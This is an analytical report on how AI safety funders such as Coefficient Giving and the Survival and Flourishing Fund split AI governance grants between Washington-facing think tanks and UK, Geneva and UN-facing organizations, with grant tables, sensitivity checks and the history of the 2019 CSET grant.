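# How AI safety funders divide their money between Washington policy groups and UK, Geneva and UN-facing organizations

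## Which organizations and funders are being compared?

AI governance is the work of deciding which rules, institutions and agreements should bind the people who build and use artificial intelligence, and of persuading governments and companies to adopt them. The nonprofits compared here concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Their staff write policy papers, brief officials, train people who later take government jobs, and bring together experts from rival countries. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It invited proposals for such work in six subject areas, with a deadline in January 2026. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grant opportunities, these areas include governance frameworks and cooperation, legal rules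 on accountability and liability, and threat modeling, which means working out in detail how a disaster might happen.

AI safety work has almost no paying customers, so it depends on donations. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Ben Smith that philanthropists should fund such work because governments move too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He also said that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropists can meanwhile pay for expertise that regulators might hire later. Berger's job includes attracting donors, and Smith had asked him about Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Still, his point about companies seems to apply even more to policy groups. A think tank's advice on regulating AI developers would be hard to trust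 if those developers paid its salaries, and a think tank that depends on government contracts is poorly placed to criticize the government.

### The funders and their size

Coefficient Giving is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a yearly grant round funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they earn from their companies. It has a small fund for global catastrophic risks. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments. The Astralis Foundation is a newer British and Swedish body that pools money from more than a dozen donors. It is much less well known than the other five, but it is relevant here because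 its stated focus is Asia (including China) and Europe.

Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, publishes the fullest public tally, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses. The bulletin leaves out Founders Pledge, so the Founders Pledge row below is based on that organization's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

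| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| SFF | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Founders Pledge | no figure | just over $1M, January to June only |

These sums are for AI safety as a whole, much of which is technical research, so they can't be used as estimates of governance spending. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It describes these figures as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organizations), and the description does not mention policy. Manifund reached its higher 2025 figure by adding up the public database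 entries for two Coefficient Giving funds, and it notes that the database omits some very large grants.

The forecasts for the smaller funders are less reliable. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast a 2026 total of $350 million for Longview by doubling the six-month rise in a running total on Longview's website. By November the forecast had dropped to $200 million. Macroscopic's $100 million probably overstates its AI grants, because its profile on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, gives "up to $100M" a year for grants and investments together, and its causes include animal welfare.

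The funders also overlap. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main 2026 round and supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended. Grants from Coefficient Giving and SFF to the same organization may therefore be less independent than they appear, since both can draw on Moskovitz's money, although different people evaluate the organization.

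### How each one chooses grants

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of its grants themselves. A grantmaker investigates an organization, often after approaching it first, and typically needs active approval from only one other person to make a grant. The process can be very quick, as when Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. Staff also encourage existing grantees to ask for more money and recruit founders for organizations they think should exist. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls, such as the one on AI governance. Since July 2026, one team has handled US AI policy and another has handled AI governance and international policy, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

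This makes the judgment and contacts of a few people unusually important. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues that the field's main shortage is of advisers who can find and vet opportunities, and that there are very few of them while donors have money waiting to be given. If that is right, an organization in Geneva may go without a grant simply because no grantmaker has had time to learn how the UN works.

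SFF has outside evaluators judge applications through what it calls the S-process (S for "simulation"), described in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, gave the applications marginal utility functions, which are curves showing the value of the next dollar to an applicant. These curves normally fall as the applicant receives more. The Recommenders discussed the applications and revised their curves. Tallinn drew similar curves for the Recommenders to express how much he wanted to defer to each. Software then distributed the money in small steps. Each step went to the Recommender with the highest current value on Tallinn's curves, then to the application with the highest current value on that Recommender's curves. At the end, Tallinn could adjust the amounts.

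The simplest such curve is a straight line, *u*(*x*) = *a*(1 − *x*/*b*), where *a* is the value of the first dollar and *b* is the sum at which another dollar is worth nothing. In an invented example, a Recommender has $400,000 to allocate. She gives group A a first-dollar value of 10 and a limit of $500,000, and group B a value of 8 and a limit of $1 million. The first $100,000 goes to A, which lowers the value of A's next dollar to 8. The software then divides the rest so that the next dollar is worth the same for both groups, and A ends up with about $186,000 and B with $214,000. B gets the bigger grant even though the Recommender valued A's first dollar more. So the size of an SFF grant reflects how much more an organization could usefully spend as well as how good the Recommender thinks it is.

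The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its Recommenders into three tracks, and every Recommender can assess every eligible application. For 2026, SFF planned a Main Track of six people with $10–20 million, plus a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with three people and $2–4 million. The Freedom Track is about avoiding concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is about using AI to empower the disempowered. According to Manifund, the Freedom Track ended up with $31.22 million, which was far more than planned and about half the round. SFF also averages all the Recommenders' curves with equal weight to create a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which it uses to produce a separate set of recommendations.

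The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed its system to favor projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, so one enthusiast can be enough to get an organization funded. It says the resulting list does not represent the group's average opinion. This shows in the 2025 list, where the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, received its whole recommendation from the Main Track. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received nothing from that track and depended mostly on the Fairness Track and the synthetic average. I would guess that a different panel could have recommended nothing for the Simon Institute.

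The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to charities in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US", so charities in London and Geneva qualify, but one in Beijing presumably does not.

Some SFF money comes as a matching pledge, which the recipient can claim only by raising money elsewhere. The recipient chooses the matching rate. At the lowest rate, 0.25x, it must raise four outside dollars for each dollar from SFF, and in return the algorithm scores its application more favorably.

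Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors who give over $1 million a year, and they decide whether to follow its recommendations. Longview's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation that ends in a recommendation only if at least two staff members consider the opportunity exceptional. The donor then gets a written report that includes the best case against the grant and some numerical predictions about its effects. Longview also runs the Frontier AI Fund, a private fund from which its own staff make grants directly.

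Founders Pledge also relies on its researchers. It made five AI grants in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic finds most of its grants through its own research and does not answer most proposals, while Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. Outside SFF, then, a policy group usually gets money because a grantmaker has noticed it.

### Sorting the recipients

Classifying an organization as "Washington" or "multilateral" combines three separate questions: where it has its office, which government it addresses, and how it expects states to coordinate.

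Even an organization's location can be hard to establish, because the charity that receives its grant may be based elsewhere. In SFF's 2025 list, the receiving charity for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, is Founders Pledge, Inc. For the Oxford China Policy Lab, it is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity. Sorting the list by receiving charity would count both British organizations as American.

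A group's audience is a better guide to what a grant funds than where the group is based. RAND is based in California, but its Technology and Security Policy Center mainly serves policymakers in Washington. CLTR, according to Founders Pledge, has worked directly with senior UK officials on AI and biosecurity for several years, and its 2026 grant pays for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. This advice and advocacy is aimed at one national government, so, like lobbying Congress, it isn't multilateral (conducted among many states, usually through a standing institution).

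An organization's location also does not determine its approach to international coordination. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, argues for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and it makes that argument largely to American politicians. Founders Pledge hopes that other countries will copy Britain's institutions, which would not require a treaty. A Washington group might want a deal between the United States and China, or it might want the United States to act alone.

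The comparison works better with four groups than with two. A *Washington-facing* organization is one whose main audience is the US Congress, US agencies or the White House, wherever its office is. This group includes RAND's center, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Watney co-founded before he joined Coefficient Giving.

The *UK-based* group includes CLTR, GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university program. Unlike the other three groups, it is named for its members' location, because they share a country but not an audience.

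A *UN-facing* organization mainly addresses the United Nations system and the diplomats accredited to it. The Simon Institute is the clear example among the organizations that the main AI safety funders support. The Millennium Project, a futures-research network based in Washington, is a borderline example because it has pressed the UN General Assembly to take up advanced AI, but AI is only part of its work.

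Some groups run *unofficial dialogues*, also known as track 2, between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world. Its backers include the Packard Foundation, which is not one of the usual AI safety funders (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a similar dialogue on AI and national security.

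Of the money that SFF recommended in 2025 for CLTR, GovAI and the Simon Institute together, a little over three-quarters was for the two British organizations, CLTR and GovAI. Classifying all three as "multilateral" would therefore overstate support for UN-facing work about fourfold.

GovAI is the hardest organization to classify. It does research and trains people for careers in AI policy, has offices in London and Washington, and reaches officials in both capitals as well as AI companies. SFF's 2025 recommendation was for general support, which GovAI may spend on any of its work, so public records don't show how much went to each office. This report counts GovAI as UK-based, so any total for the UK group includes some work meant for Washington.

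The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counts as Washington-facing because its main audience is American, even when its subject is other countries. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the text of its 2025 Coefficient Giving grant, which describes a think tank working on AI policy and standards, compute governance (control over the chips that AI needs) and international governance. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for roughly 130 organizations in the US and elsewhere, fits none of the four groups because its audience is the field itself.

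## How much money goes to each group?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round and published nearly all of its recommendations in one list with amounts. About $5.7 million was for Washington-facing organizations and about $4.4 million for AI policy groups outside the United States, including $400,000 for the Simon Institute, the only clearly UN-facing organization on the list. Coefficient Giving's records are less complete, but its published grants also show far less money going to Geneva than to London or Washington.

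### SFF's 2025 round, line by line

The table covers organizations that mainly work on AI policy. The Washington group is defined by audience, and most of the others by location. The table leaves out technical laboratories, training programs and individual researchers. Each amount is SFF's full recommendation, and the last column shows how much of it SFF offered only as a matching pledge.

| Organization | Recommended | Of which matching pledge |
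|---|---|---|
| **Washington-facing** | **$5,677,000** | **$322,000** |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | none |
| RAND Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | none |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | none |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | $572,000 | $300,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | none |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | none |
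| **UK-based** | **$2,351,000** | **$973,000** |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 | $239,000 |
| CLTR | $565,000 | $38,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | none |
| **UN-facing** | **$400,000** | **none** |
| Simon Institute | $400,000 | none |
| **Other countries** | **$1,677,000** | **$147,000** |
| ILINA Program (Kenya) | $369,000 | none |
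| The Future Society | $336,000 | none |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $336,000 | $36,000 |
| Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA) | $325,000 | none |
| SaferAI (France) | $311,000 | $111,000 |

The Washington groups received 16.5% of the round and the other policy groups together received 12.9%, a ratio of 1.28 to 1. In total, the 17 organizations received $10.1 million, a little under a third of the round. Most of the rest went to technical research and biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that classifies all 89 recipients based on their websites, puts about 86% of the money in AI and 7% in biosecurity. By that estimate, the policy groups received about a third of SFF's AI money.

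CLTR, GovAI and the Simon Institute, the organizations people most often mean when they talk about funding "international" AI governance, together received $1.72 million, or 5.0% of the round. The AI Policy Institute alone received only slightly less.

Even the 5% is generous, because $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000 was a matching pledge. GovAI chose the lowest matching rate, so it had to raise about $2.78 million from other donors by 30 September 2026 to collect the whole pledge. SFF's list does not show whether it did. The Simon Institute's $400,000 and $527,000 of CLTR's money had no matching condition. Counting only unconditional money, SFF gave the Geneva-based Simon Institute more than six times the $60,000 it gave GovAI.

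GovAI accepted this condition in return for a better score, so the small unconditional sum is poor evidence that SFF's evaluators rated GovAI poorly. Counting the conditional money as already received would overstate the British total, possibly by $973,000 out of $2.35 million.

The Washington total needs a smaller correction. SFF pays advances, called Speculation Grants, during a funding round, and an organization keeps its advance even if the final recommendation is smaller. The Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 when SFF recommended $383,000. Counting the larger amount raises the Washington total to $5.81 million.

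### How much the sorting matters

Several of these placements are arguable. GovAI has an office in Washington, and IAPS also works on international governance. The Future Society is an American-registered charity that also works in Europe. CASA is hard to place from SFF's list, which gives only its name and the name of the American charity that receives its money, Rethink Priorities.

Some of the table's omissions are just as arguable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which SFF awarded $1.61 million, aims its case for a halt to AI development largely at American politicians. The AI Futures Project ($2.04 million) publishes forecasts of AI development, while Palisade Research ($1.13 million) and CivAI ($600,000) demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities. Washington policymakers are an important audience for all three, but these groups also write for researchers and the general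 public. The table also leaves out three smaller European groups that work on standards, whistleblowing and law: the AI Standards Lab, OAISIS and the Dutch foundation Legal Safety Lab. They received $680,000 in total.

The next table shows what happens to the ratio when each choice is changed on its own.

| Change to the count | Washington | Outside the US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.68M | $4.43M | 1.28 |
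| Move IAPS to the non-US side | $5.11M | $5.00M | 1.02 |
| Add the three European groups | $5.68M | $5.11M | 1.11 |
| Move The Future Society to Washington | $6.01M | $4.09M | 1.47 |
| Leave out all matching pledges | $5.36M | $3.31M | 1.62 |
| Add MIRI to Washington | $7.28M | $4.43M | 1.64 |
| Move GovAI to Washington | $6.43M | $3.67M | 1.75 |
| Add MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Palisade and CivAI to Washington | $11.05M | $4.43M | 2.50 |

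The ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 2.5, depending on choices on which reasonable people would differ. Any single figure for SFF's "Washington share" depends mostly on how one classifies MIRI, the AI Futures Project and GovAI.

The figure for UN-facing work is much more robust. Washington groups received about 14 times as much as the Simon Institute. Adding the Millennium Project, the borderline case, barely changes that ratio, because SFF recommended $15,950 for it. None of the other changes would raise the UN-facing share above 1.2% of the round. The broader "outside the US" total is sizable mainly because it includes groups in Oxford and London.

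No organization on the 2025 list mainly runs unofficial dialogues between rival countries, although the Oxford China Policy Lab comes fairly close in subject matter. The Safe AI Forum, which SFF supported in 2024, is not on the list.

### The 2024 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $19.86 million in its main 2024 round, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The figures below leave out a separate $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce limits on how AI chips are used. Sorting the 2024 recipients in the same way gives a different result.

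| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington-facing | $2.80M | $5.68M |
| UK-based | $1.58M | $2.35M |
| UN-facing | $0.36M | $0.40M |
| Unofficial dialogues | $0.58M | none |
| Other countries | $0.80M | $1.68M |
| All groups outside Washington | $3.33M | $4.43M |
| Ratio, Washington to the rest | 0.84 | 1.28 |

The 2024 amounts for individual organizations add up to slightly more than the total SFF announced, so shares of that round are accurate only to within about one percentage point. This discrepancy is too small to explain the change in the ratio.

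In 2024, SFF gave somewhat more to policy groups outside Washington than to those in it, and in 2025 it did the reverse. Two grantees account for about 87% of the $2.88 million rise in Washington funding. The AI Policy Institute went from $142,000 to $1.64 million, and RAND's center, which was not on the 2024 list, received $1.02 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had received more than half of the Washington money in 2024, dropped from $1.62 million to $772,000. Because one enthusiastic evaluator can get an organization funded, swings like these may come from a change of panel or a change in who applied, rather than a change of mind about Washington.

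The three "international" organizations' combined share of the round fell from a little over 7% to 5%. CLTR's recommendation fell by nearly half, from $1.08 million to $565,000, while the Simon Institute's rose slightly, from $364,000 to $400,000. GovAI was not on the 2024 list. SFF does not publish rejected applications, so it is unclear whether its evaluators turned GovAI down or GovAI never applied.

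Totals also vary a lot from year to year. SFF and its partners distributed about $42 million across two rounds in 2023, including $9.62 million organized by a separate program, Lightspeed Grants. That was more than in either of the next two years, so the growth from 2024 to 2025 was partly a recovery, and a comparison starting in 2023 would make SFF appear to be shrinking.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but the main round alone came to $63.13 million. Tallinn gave about $34.1 million of that, almost exactly the size of the whole 2025 round. His giving through the main round was therefore roughly flat, and the growth came from a second donor, Moskovitz.

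The 2025 shares are not a reliable guide to how the 2026 total was divided, because half of the 2026 money came through the Freedom Track. Its evaluators had supplied well over half of the Washington groups' money in 2025 and none of the Simon Institute's. If the 2026 panel had similar preferences, the Washington share probably rose. This is a weak guess, because the panel was different and was distributing two people's money.

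### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving made all the grants below under its former name, Open Philanthropy. It does not hold one big annual round, so there is no single list of its grants. Because the grants run for different periods, the comparison uses yearly averages where a grant's length is known.

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,461,194 to the **Simon Institute** in 2024 for general support over two years, or about $731,000 a year. This was probably its first grant to the institute, because its entries for repeat grantees usually mention the previous grant and this one doesn't.

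Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million to CLTR over three years, which it converted to $5.12 million, and promised to match CLTR's fundraising pound for pound up to another £3 million ($4 million). CLTR would therefore get about $1.7 million a year guaranteed, and about $3 million a year if it raises the full £3 million. The money was for work on both AI and biosecurity, so only part of it counts as AI governance funding.

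The matching offer also makes the funders' contributions harder to separate. If SFF's grants to CLTR count as fundraising, which is unclear from the entry, each SFF dollar may have brought in a second dollar from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's money could in principle also help CLTR claim its small SFF matching pledge.

**GovAI.** Open Philanthropy listed ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling $12.99 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million for research and a "talent pipeline" for people entering the field. It also mentions a May 2025 grant that is missing from the February list, so the total is higher than $15.8 million.

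Most of these entries don't state how long the funding lasts, and some of the grants overlap. One of the two November 2024 grants, for $400,000, covered two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* (2024). The best available yearly average is therefore $4.2 million, which is the total of the grants dated 2023 to 2025 ($12.74 million, excluding the May grant) divided by three. Awards rose from $3 million in 2023 to $3.5 million in 2024 and at least $6.2 million in 2025.

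IAPS, a Washington-facing think tank, received $11,510,081 over two years, or about $5.8 million a year, according to the database entry copied in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. That is about 14 times as much as an earlier Open Philanthropy grant of $828,049, which went mostly to salaries and running costs, although the new grant may also cover a longer period.

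Putting these beside SFF's 2025 recommendations gives a rough idea of each organization's yearly support from the two funders.

| Organization | Coefficient Giving, per year | SFF, 2025 | Together | SFF's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS (Washington-facing) | $5.76M | $0.57M | $6.33M | 9% |
| GovAI (UK-based) | $4.25M | $0.76M | $5.00M | 15% |
| CLTR (UK-based) | $1.71M, or $3.04M with full matching | $0.57M | $2.27M | 25% |
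| Simon Institute (UN-facing) | $0.73M | $0.40M | $1.13M | 35% |

The table mixes money that Coefficient Giving spread over several years with a single SFF round, so small differences aren't meaningful. Large differences should still hold. For example, Coefficient Giving gives IAPS about eight times as much per year as it gives the Simon Institute, and GovAI about six times as much.

Coefficient Giving gives the two British organizations, CLTR and GovAI, a combined eight dollars or so for every dollar it gives the Simon Institute in Geneva, compared with about three dollars at SFF. SFF's recommendation for the institute was close to the mean of roughly $386,000 across that round's 89 recipients. One year of Coefficient Giving's grant to the institute equals about 0.2% of the roughly $400 million in public AI safety grants that Manifund counted for the funder in 2025.

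The Simon Institute depends more on Coefficient Giving's renewal decision than these small sums might suggest. Its two-year grant was due to run out in 2026. Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' public entries list only that grant, and there is no published evidence of a renewal. Coefficient Giving may have renewed it anyway, because it leaves some grants out of its database. If it did not, the institute lost nearly two-thirds of what it was getting from these two funders.

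The entries for four other grants don't list a duration. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford $5,423,018 for its AI Governance Initiative. Even if spread over five years, that grant would be larger per year than the Simon Institute's. The Safe AI Forum received two grants totaling $1,167,513. Among Washington groups, SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on policy for testing AI systems, received $1,610,178 in March 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*.

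These entries don't give a reliable Washington-to-London ratio for Coefficient Giving because they omit its large grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government offices, and RAND. The entries total roughly $16.8 million for London and $13.1 million for Washington (counting GovAI's 2025 grants and the full value of the others), but the real Washington total is certainly higher. The entries show that British groups get substantial, repeated support from Coefficient Giving, while the UN-facing group has one modest grant on record.

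### Money outside the two big funders

The Packard Foundation also funds the Safe AI Forum's dialogues, with 12-month grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. With Coefficient Giving's two grants and SFF's $580,000 from 2024, the Forum's recorded funding totals about $2.2 million, a fifth of it from Packard. Counting only AI safety funders would therefore understate the money behind unofficial dialogues.

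A new source of money may soon matter more than any of these. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals, due by 23 October 2026, on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis and Macroscopic expect to give away about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. That total is more than twice what SFF recommended in 2025 for all the non-US policy groups in the first table.

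Astralis promises final decisions within eight weeks, so the recipients should be known by about the end of the year. They may well include British organizations, since one of the call's five themes is building leverage for middle powers, and Britain is an obvious one. UN-facing groups have less reason to be optimistic, because none of the five headings mentions the United Nations. A Geneva group could probably fit its work under another theme, helping the great powers coordinate, if it could explain what the UN adds to talks between Washington and Beijing.

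### What the records miss

The biggest gap in the data is unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving deliberately leaves some grants out of its database, and the front page links to Open Philanthropy's principles for choosing which to include. Manifund's author tried to estimate the funder's total but could not find out how much AI safety money went unlisted. The only clue in the bulletin is that Coefficient Giving's total giving in 2025 was reportedly around $1 billion, some $600 million more than its public AI grants. Much of that difference must have gone to the funder's dozen or so other causes, so it isn't a useful upper limit on unlisted AI safety grants.

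Gifts made through advisers are almost as hard to track. Most of the $60 million or more that Longview directed in 2025 was other people's money, and those donors don't have to announce where it went. A tenth of that total would be more than everything SFF recommended for Washington policy groups, and about 15 times SFF's grant to the Simon Institute in Geneva. I have no evidence that Longview directed that much to either city, but one or two large private gifts could reverse the smaller ratios above.

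Grants made through intermediaries, organizations that take in money and pass it on, can be counted twice or not at all. Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row of its table, as when Coefficient Giving funds a body that then makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, has raised about $30 million in three years but has not reported how much it has spent. Since 2024, SFF's Initiative Committee has also made grants without applications, and the rounds counted above do not include them.

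The last difficulty is that general support is hard to assign to either group, and better record-keeping by funders wouldn't fully solve this. All 17 recommendations in the first table were for general support, so the uncertainty over GovAI's two offices applies to some degree to the whole table. The largest example is Coefficient Giving's grant of $28,675,000 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki, to FAR.AI, a technical research organization that also runs events and policy work. The grant was mainly to expand FAR.AI's research team, but it also paid for a new governance team. If a tenth of it went to governance, that would be about $960,000 a year, more than Coefficient Giving's yearly support for the Simon Institute. The wiki entry doesn't specify which governments the team would try to reach.

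## Why did funders put so much into Washington?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began spending heavily on AI policy in Washington in 2019, before it knew which AI policies it wanted. It paid for advice to the US government and for training people who could give that advice. Its staff have explained this approach several times but have written very little about why they chose the American government. Their clearest explanation of that choice is in two footnotes.

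### The founding grant

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies AI and other new technologies as matters of national security. In its public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy said it expected governments to face growing pressure to act if AI kept improving quickly. It reasoned that the results would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, so good advice would be useful whichever laws or budgets came up.

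Open Philanthropy also thought that national security and foreign policy officials cared too much about technological superiority. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig that it had paid to publicize. Danzig argued that a country with the best technology can still suffer an accident or end up in an arms race that makes both sides less safe.

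Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET rested on Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in private conversations with defense and intelligence leaders, and believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible per dollar. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. After Matheny left for the Biden White House, Open Philanthropy continued its support, and in August 2021 it granted CSET another $38.9 million over three years. CSET reported more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025, and said that it had grown to over 50 full-time staff and published more than 120 reports.

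In its 2019 write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy also listed its worries. One was that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on heavy regulation, which could be premature and harmful. Critics now accuse Open Philanthropy of pushing for that kind of regulation.

### Why the United States?

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, later led the funder's work on AI governance. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) opens with the Nunn-Lugar Act as an example of what such grants might achieve. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, which produced a report on the danger by Ash Carter and others. Carnegie's president then arranged for Carter and his co-authors to meet Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill that Carter helped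 to draft. By 2013 the resulting program had helped former Soviet states eliminate over 7,600 warheads.

Open Philanthropy's Washington grants follow much the same route as Nunn-Lugar, from a foundation to experts to Congress. But Nunn-Lugar was an exceptional success, and it doesn't show how often this route works. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective.

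His essay also explains why the early money went to research, training and advice more than to campaigns for specific laws. Muehlhauser was unsure whether some policies would help or do harm. Tighter rules in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing almost nothing, which is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 units on average. If half of that 60% were instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value would fall to 40 − 30 = 10 units, a quarter of the original value.

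This argument favors flexible spending on people and knowledge, but it would apply equally well in Brussels or Geneva. The main text of the essay gives no reason for concentrating on the US. Its examples do show an early division of labor. Muehlhauser cited GovAI, then at Oxford, for research and fieldbuilding, and cited CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington institution that ran AI seminars for congressional staff, for advice to governments.

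Three years later, Muehlhauser (2023) explained the choice of the US in a footnote to *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He wrote that "the US is plausibly the most important jurisdiction anyway", because the leading companies are there and many other countries sometimes follow its example. He added, "I know much less about politics and policymaking in other countries." He presented the list as his own tentative opinions, not the funder's.

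Most of the 12 ideas would be hard for a government to carry out without authority over the companies that develop advanced AI and design its chips. The ideas include export controls on the most powerful AI models, licenses to develop such models, mandatory security features on advanced chips, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and so is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI.

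Muehlhauser explained in another footnote why the list contains no treaty. He wrote that global regulation is needed, but that he had not seen a proposal for a new multilateral agreement or institution that he expected to be "both feasible and effective". He guessed that the US should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with its October 2022 controls on chip exports. So in 2023 the person in charge of the largest AI governance budget already had a reason not to start at the UN.

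His remark about knowing less about other countries is a different kind of reason, since it concerns the funder and would not hold for one with better contacts abroad. This gap in knowledge also tends to reinforce itself, because a funder that hires people who know Washington will hear about more good projects there. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), wrote more broadly in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that limited money, staff and knowledge, and a sense of its comparative advantages, constrain what Open Philanthropy can do about catastrophic risks.

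Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, and his colleague Oehlsen put slightly more weight on international work in a later account, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They list "multilateral work" among the policy efforts they find valuable, with one line on research into possible international institutions and ways to coordinate. They also write that democracies must keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. The emphasis has clearly changed since the 2019 warning about superiority, but the two positions are compatible because a country can try to stay ahead and still guard against accidents.

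### Where large grants fit

Washington also had organizations that could spend a lot of money. Georgetown could house a new think tank, CSET, whose founding team had worked at the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. RAND, a research organization with a long history of government work, could take millions at a time. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million in one gift, to spend at the discretion of Matheny, who was by then RAND's chief executive. He assigned the money to its Technology and Security Policy Center.

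Grant size matters because grantmakers are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2026 hiring post that each of its grantmakers on catastrophic risks handles more than $10 million a year on average. One grant the size of RAND's May 2023 biosecurity grant would account for $10 million. Reaching that total would take about seven grants the size of the Simon Institute's, and each would need its own investigation. A busy grantmaker therefore has a reason to prefer large recipients, even if she thinks a small one in Geneva would use each dollar just as well.

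Washington's capacity to absorb money has limits, however. In his 2026 essay *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a writer sympathetic to AI safety, complains that only a handful of safety advocacy organizations work there and that most of them think alike about tactics. He expects employees of AI companies to become rich when their firms go public and to find few good places to give. If they all fund the same few groups, he argues, they will provoke a backlash. He is writing about advocacy and political spending, so his complaint is consistent with the evidence that think tanks like RAND and CSET can absorb large research grants.

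### What the money buys

Much of the money pays for analysis, such as CSET's reports and briefings. CSET's stated goals in 2019 also included preparing its staff and students for policy jobs, so its research grants partly funded training.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service does this more directly. Its technology fellows work for members of Congress, committees, federal agencies and think tanks, but Horizon pays them. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) explains that this is legal in government offices because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to cover such salaries. A Senate office gets an AI adviser without paying for one, and the fellow gets experience that can lead to a permanent job.

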